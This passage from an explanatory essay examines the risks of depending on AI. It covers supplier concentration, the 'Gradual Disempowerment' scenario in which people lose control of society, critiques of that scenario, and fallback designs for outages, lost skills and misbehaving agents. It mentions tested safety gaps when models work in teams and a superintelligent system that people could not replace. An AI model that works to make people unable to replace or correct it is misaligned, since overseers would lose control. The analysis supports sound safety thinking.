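Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks that forced a conflict between two goals. On another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points, the smallest of the five models. A hospital therefore couldn't assume a team was safe just because the same model had done well alone or on a different job.

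### Few suppliers and less human influence

A few companies supply the leading AI models. They can raise prices, change how a model behaves, or stop selling it. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude. Customers can reduce this risk with open-weight models, because a supplier can't take back a model that a customer has downloaded, but they need their own computers to run it.

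Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose control of society even if no company or AI system seizes power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI does more of the work, they may need people less and have less reason to serve them.

Each step could seem sensible to those who take it. A company that insists on human managers might lose business to one that uses AI, and a government that restricts AI might fall behind its rivals. People who had lost economic power would then have less political power to protect what remained. This could happen without a sudden breakthrough, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. If people could never regain their influence, the result would be an existential catastrophe.

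Oil wealth is a rough analogy. Some political scientists argue that governments with large oil revenues respond less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions might similarly protect people's influence if they are in place before AI takes over most work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is doubtful, because people who saw their influence shrinking could vote for limits on AI or go on strike while they still had some power. They could also ask trustworthy AI systems to warn them and defend their interests. But a warning would not remove the pressure to compete. Even if every company wanted people to stay in charge, each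 might be afraid to act alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore calls for international coordination and regulation, but this remedy depends on the same institutions that have struggled with climate change and biological weapons.

### What careful design can fix

Refusing to depend on AI can also lead to deaths. Suppose doctors find dangerous growths in 28% of patients on their own and 34% with AI, but only 22% if they have come to depend on AI and it fails. On average, they find more growths with AI as long as it works more than half the time. If it works 99% of the time, they find growths in almost 34% of patients.

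However, the average is a poor guide to catastrophes. A disaster that cut off electricity and networks could make AI unavailable for months, just when people most needed it. People can protect against this by keeping a manual fallback, without giving up AI's everyday benefits. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Ships still use satellites every day. Hospitals could similarly have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, which would also show whether their skills were declining.

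| Cost of dependence | What design can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | Use suppliers with separate data centers, and practice working without AI | Suppliers may still share power, networks or chip factories |
| Shared mistakes | Add checks by people, laboratory tests and physical barriers | Some errors will get past every check |
| Lost skills | Schedule regular work without AI | Practice takes time and may give some patients worse care |
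| Misbehaving agents | Limit their access and make someone responsible for the whole system | Rare failures in unfamiliar situations |
| Powerful suppliers | Keep an open-weight model ready | Few organizations can afford to train a leading model |
| Less human influence | Reserve some decisions for people by law | Rivals can gain by ignoring the rule |

A human fallback works best where AI improves a job that people already do. But if an AI system did the work of 1,000 analysts and an agency kept 50 who could do it by hand, those 50 could cover only 5% of the work in an outage. People could not take over work that had always been too fast or difficult for them, even with practice. The extreme case would be a superintelligent system that kept civilization safe from every new threat. People could set up several independent monitors for it and still have no way to replace it.

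Fallbacks also cost money in years when nothing goes wrong, which is why California gave up its mobile hospitals. A company with cheaper rivals would face even more pressure to cut its spare staff. Governments could remove this competitive disadvantage by requiring every hospital and power company to keep a fallback, much as Finland requires shelters in large buildings.
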